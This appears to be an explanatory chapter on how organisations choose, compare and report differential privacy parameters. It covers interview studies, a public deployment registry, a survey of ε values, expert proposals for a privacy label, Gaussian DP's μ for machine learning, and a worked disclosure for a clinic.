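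For *Differential Privacy in Practice* (2019), Dwork, Kohli and Mulligan interviewed 11 people at seven organisations. These were all the organisations they knew to be using differential privacy in 2016: three technology companies and four others, in government, telecommunications, energy and academic research. The interviewees described four ways of setting ε:

- Some simulated the system at different settings until the results were accurate enough for the product.
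- Some took an earlier deployment as a starting point and calculated the ε that would give the same accuracy in the new system.
- One team estimated how easily an attacker could identify someone from repeated reports and set ε to prevent it. The results were more than accurate enough, so the team collected less data.
- One interviewee gave a total ε of 0.1 and a δ of 10⁻⁵, and called this "an arbitrary choice".

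Only the team that began by considering an attacker put privacy before accuracy. The budgets also differed widely. Another organisation, for example, was considering an ε of 1 to 4 over a year. Several interviewees had trouble explaining to colleagues why a budget could run out. Simulations with sliders were more convincing than theorems, which convinced few people.

Dwork and colleagues found that organisations shared little about these decisions, but also saw deeper reasons for the lack of consensus. For many tasks nobody knows the most accurate algorithm, so nobody knows how small ε could be for a given accuracy. Large values of ε are also hard to compare across methods. Suppose a survey asks 1,000 people whether they floss, at ε = 10. If each person's phone randomizes the answer, it almost never sends a false one, so the surveyor gets a nearly perfect list of who flosses. If a trusted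 holder instead adds noise to the total, readers see only the total. An attacker who already knows 999 of the answers can work out the last one either way, but anyone else learns far less from the total than from the list. At a small ε, both methods would hide each person's answer from everyone.

The proposed registry would therefore ask for more than ε. For each dataset, an organisation would state:

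1. how information about one person could reach someone else;
2. the unit of privacy;
3. the ε for each unit;
4. how fast the privacy loss grows over time;
5. the loss at which the organisation stops using the data;
6. the variant of differential privacy;
7. the reasons for all these choices.

Dwork and colleagues doubted that companies would volunteer this information. A company may think secrecy makes attacks harder, or fear being held liable if a public statement turns out to be wrong. The researchers called for a disclosure law like the "right to know" laws, which open organisations' practices to public scrutiny.

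### The registry that exists

No such law followed, but volunteers built a registry. The start-up Oblivious made a first version in 2024, and the OpenDP project developed it further. According to OpenDP's *Launching the Differential Privacy Deployments Registry*, the registry went live in September 2025. In the same month NIST published a draft by Howarth, Altman and colleagues (2025), *A Community-Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry*, on how to run it. Slides from February 2026, *Launching a Community-Driven Registry for DP Deployments*, give a plan for NIST to launch its own hosted version around August 2026.

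Organisations can choose how much to disclose:

| Tier | What an entry states |
|---|---|
| 1 | Publisher, description, intended use, year, region and sector |
| 2 | Also the variant of differential privacy, the unit, the privacy-loss parameters, who adds the noise, and whether the organisation publishes once or repeatedly |
| 3 | Also the exact definition of neighbouring datasets, figures published without noise, whom people must trust, when the budget renews, any tuning on real data, the software, and the reasons for the choices |

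The prototype had 21 entries, ten of them in Tier 3. OpenDP moved much of this material into the live registry. The researchers who wrote the entries did not try to cover every deployment, and they included few machine learning models. An editorial board is to check whether entries are complete, but not the quality of the deployments.

*Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* reports on 16 practitioners who each used the prototype registry for about an hour. Besides ε, they considered whether the data needed protection and whether the unit of privacy made sense. They also tended to think deployments with more detailed entries were better, although the researchers had told them that the tiers measured only transparency. This gives organisations a reason to disclose more, but a detailed entry can still describe a weak guarantee.

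The participants also saw reasons to stay out of a registry. Critics and regulators could use a detailed entry against the organisation. An entry could reveal that a company collects sensitive data the public did not know about. A weak deployment would look bad beside stronger ones, and filling in the form takes time. Company projects change often, so somebody would have to keep the entries up to date. The participants' worries about criticism and regulation support Dwork and colleagues' case for a law, since a voluntary registry will probably leave out the deployments that most need scrutiny.

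### What a survey of deployments found

*Differential Privacy Configurations in the Real World*, by Khavkin and Toch, reviews 140 documents. Of these, 42 describe deployments by companies, governments and non-profits, 81 are academic papers that apply differential privacy, and 17 give background. The table shows the median ε and how many documents gave each kind of reason for the choice.

| | Companies | Government and non-profit | Academic papers |
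|---|---|---|---|
| Median ε | 2.7 | 5.8 | 0.1 |
| No reason | 8 | 2 | 48 |
| Arbitrary choice | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Usual practice | 6 | 1 | 12 |
| Weighing privacy against accuracy | 9 | 0 | 3 |
| A fixed requirement for accuracy or privacy | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Law, policy or ethics | 4 | 3 | 0 |

Academic papers may use small values of ε partly because the resulting loss of accuracy matters less in them. Researchers often test an algorithm on a fixed dataset and do not have to produce figures that anyone will use. Companies collect data continuously, and several add the noise on people's devices, which requires a larger ε for the same accuracy.

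The gap between the company and government medians is misleading because Khavkin and Toch converted repeated releases to a daily ε where they could, but left one-time releases such as the census as they were. At the company median of 2.7 a day, a person who contributes data on three days has a total ε of 8.1, which is more than the government median of 5.8.

Converting a longer period into days is also unsafe. Dividing LinkedIn's monthly ε of 34.9 by 30 gives about 1.2, but an analyst could use the whole month's budget in one day. The unit is also easy to misread. Khavkin and Toch list the unit for Google's keyboard models as one device per 24 hours, but the 24 hours is a waiting time between a phone's turns in training. The guarantee covers everything the phone contributes to the whole training run. They then rank the US English model (ε = 4.8) as less private than a Google Shopping release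 with ε = 1 per user per day. The order is reversed for somebody who uses Google Shopping on five days, because their total ε can reach 5.

Khavkin and Toch also describe Google Trends as stricter in use than in testing because ε fell from 6 to 2. But the ε of 6 was per user, while the ε of 2 is per user for each search query, so a person who contributes to four queries has a total loss of 8.

### What experts would put on a label

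A label could prevent some of these misunderstandings by showing the unit beside ε. For *We Need a Standard*, Dibia and colleagues interviewed their 12 experts between May and August 2024 about what such a label should contain. Each expert rated the items that he or she had brought up:

| Item | Important for the public | Important for technical readers |
|---|---|---|
| ε | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Unit of privacy | 6 of 8 | 7 of 7 |
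| Who adds the noise | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Accuracy | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| δ | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mechanism | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Caps and other settings | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

Seven experts thought the unit of privacy was neglected. They disagreed about whether to report accuracy, because an organisation could use it to persuade people to accept weaker protection, and because members of small groups might not take part if they learned that the results would leave them out.

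The experts agreed much less on what counts as a normal value of ε. Their suggestions ran from 0.001 to 20. Five thought values up to 4 ideal or common, two accepted values up to 10, and one accepted 20 for data with many columns. One of the two who accepted values up to 10 called anything higher "basically no privacy".

One expert suggested setting δ to 1/√n and another suggested 1/(n log n), where n is the number of people in the dataset. δ should stay well below 1/n. For a million people, 1/(n log n) is about 0.00000007, but 1/√n is 0.001, which is 1,000 times 1/n. A label that gave 1/√n as a normal value would therefore mislead readers badly.

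The prototype label has a summary for the public and a second layer that technical readers can open for details. Ten experts liked this design, and two wanted a third layer for people in between, such as demographers. Dibia and colleagues filled in the label with Wikimedia's values as an illustration. They have not tested it and do not propose it as a standard. Some experts suggested colours or grades like those on energy labels, but grades need agreed limits, and the interviews produced none.

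### One number for model training

*Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (2025), a position paper for the SatML 2026 conference, proposes that developers report the privacy of trained models with a single parameter, μ, instead of ε and δ. Under μ-Gaussian differential privacy, telling whether a person's data was used in training is at least as hard as telling which of two normal distributions a single number came from, when their means are μ standard deviations apart. An attacker who starts at even odds guesses correctly with probability at most Φ(μ/2).

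An (ε, δ) pair gives less information, because every mechanism satisfies infinitely many such pairs and a report usually states only one. The last column of the table shows the highest attack accuracy consistent with the pair alone.

| μ | ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ | Best possible accuracy of an attack | Accuracy the pair alone allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 1 | 55% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 60% | 88% |
| 1 | 4.4 | 69% | 99% |
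| 2 | 10 | 84% | 99.995% |

Comparing guarantees by ε alone can also give the wrong order when their δ values differ. Kulynych's *Goodbye (ε,δ), hello μ! Reporting privacy guarantees in machine learning* gives the example of Gaussian noise with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵, which protects people less than Gaussian noise with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹. Their μ values, about 1.31 and 1.26, give the right order, since a smaller μ means stronger protection.

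Readers should look beyond average accuracy when interpreting μ. At μ = 2, an attacker who accepts a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 can identify 14% of the people in the data and will rarely be wrong about them.

For Gaussian noise, μ equals √(2ρ), so readers can calculate μ from any published ρ. The 2020 redistricting file has a μ of about 2.3 for persons, and Wikimedia's page views have a μ of 0.17 a day. The squares of μ add up over several releases.

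Model training with DP-SGD usually fits this description well because it combines many small noisy steps. Kulynych measures the fit by "regret", the error from replacing the exact limits on attacks with a simpler summary. In one example, summarizing the guarantee as μ = 1.57 gives a regret of 0.1%, while summarizing it as ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵ gives a regret of 21%. Kulynych considers a regret below 1% negligible for most purposes.

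A single μ does not fit randomized response, so it would be a poor way to report a guarantee like Apple's. No general formula for μ is known for methods that publish only the winner of a noisy vote, which are used in some private training. For a single figure published with Laplace noise, ε is the natural choice.

Developers still have to decide which μ is acceptable. Kulynych and Honkela (2026), in *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy*, translate familiar values of ε into μ by matching how well the best attack can do. The equivalent μ depends on the attack's false-alarm rate. If one matches the ratio of correct to false identifications, ε = 1 corresponds to μ = 0.55 at a false-alarm rate of 5%, but to 0.31 at 0.1%. A report also still has to name the unit of privacy, because μ doesn't indicate whether the guarantee protects a person or a paragraph.

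### Good values or common values

Dwork and colleagues expected organisations to find sensible values of ε through trial and error and share the lessons through a registry. But organisations can learn only from errors they notice. If a clinic publishes a figure that helps an insurer identify a patient, neither the clinic nor the patient is likely to find out, and the clinic's registry entry will look the same as before. Inaccurate figures do bring complaints, so the feedback organisations receive mostly favours a larger ε. Khavkin and Toch report that the values used by companies and governments have been rising, based on a small number of deployments.

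Copying earlier choices does not correct this. Apple justified its values as consistent with those used by researchers, but about three-quarters of the academic papers in the survey gave no reason for their values or an arbitrary one. Israel's health ministry aimed to keep ε below 10 because others had. An upper limit can also become the value an organization chooses. Microsoft's researchers tested values up to ε = 4, mostly using 3, for a method that suggests email replies. The company then deployed it at 4, the most its policy allowed.

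Competition could instead push organisations towards stricter guarantees. One practitioner in the registry study wanted to be among the strictest 5 or 10% of deployments, as long as the results stayed accurate enough. Another feared that people would defend a choice by saying "everyone else was doing it". Both effects depend on which deployments the registry contains. If organisations leave out their weakest ones, the typical entry will be stricter than typical practice.

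A registry is therefore more likely to show which values of ε are common than which are good. It could still improve practice, because a reader who sees the reasons for choosing an ε can judge whether they apply elsewhere. Only Tier 3 requires those reasons, and they would be more useful if entries also recorded the accuracy achieved and the results of simulated attacks. Some practitioners wanted an authority such as NIST to mark which values are strong, which would give newcomers something better to copy than the median.

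### A complete statement

If the addiction clinic advertised only "ε = 0.3" for its quarterly patient numbers, the claim would be true of each figure but would leave out most of what a patient needs to know.

| Item | The clinic's statement |
|---|---|
| Publication | The number of patients treated in each quarter, four figures a year, on the clinic's website |
| Unit of privacy | Everything in one patient's record for a calendar year; neighbouring datasets differ by adding or removing one patient |
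| Contribution | Each patient counts once a quarter, however many visits he or she makes |
| Guarantee | ε = 0.3 for each figure and 1.2 for the year, with δ = 0 |
| Renewal | A new budget of 1.2 every January; a patient treated in every quarter for five years has a total loss of 6 |
| Noise | The clinic adds whole-number Laplace noise with an open-source library and names the version |
| Trust | Clinic staff see the true records and the health authority receives exact bills; the noise does not protect patients from either |
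| Exact figures | The clinic publishes none about its patients |
| Tuning | The clinic did not use its records to choose any setting |
| Accuracy | Each figure is within 10 of the true number at least 95% of the time |
| Risk | An employer's suspicion of 10% can rise to at most 13% after one figure, 27% after a year and 98% after five years |
| Reasons | The health authority needs figures accurate to within 10; the clinic's board decided that in any one year a suspicion may rise to 25% or triple, whichever is higher, which allows an ε of up to 1.30 |
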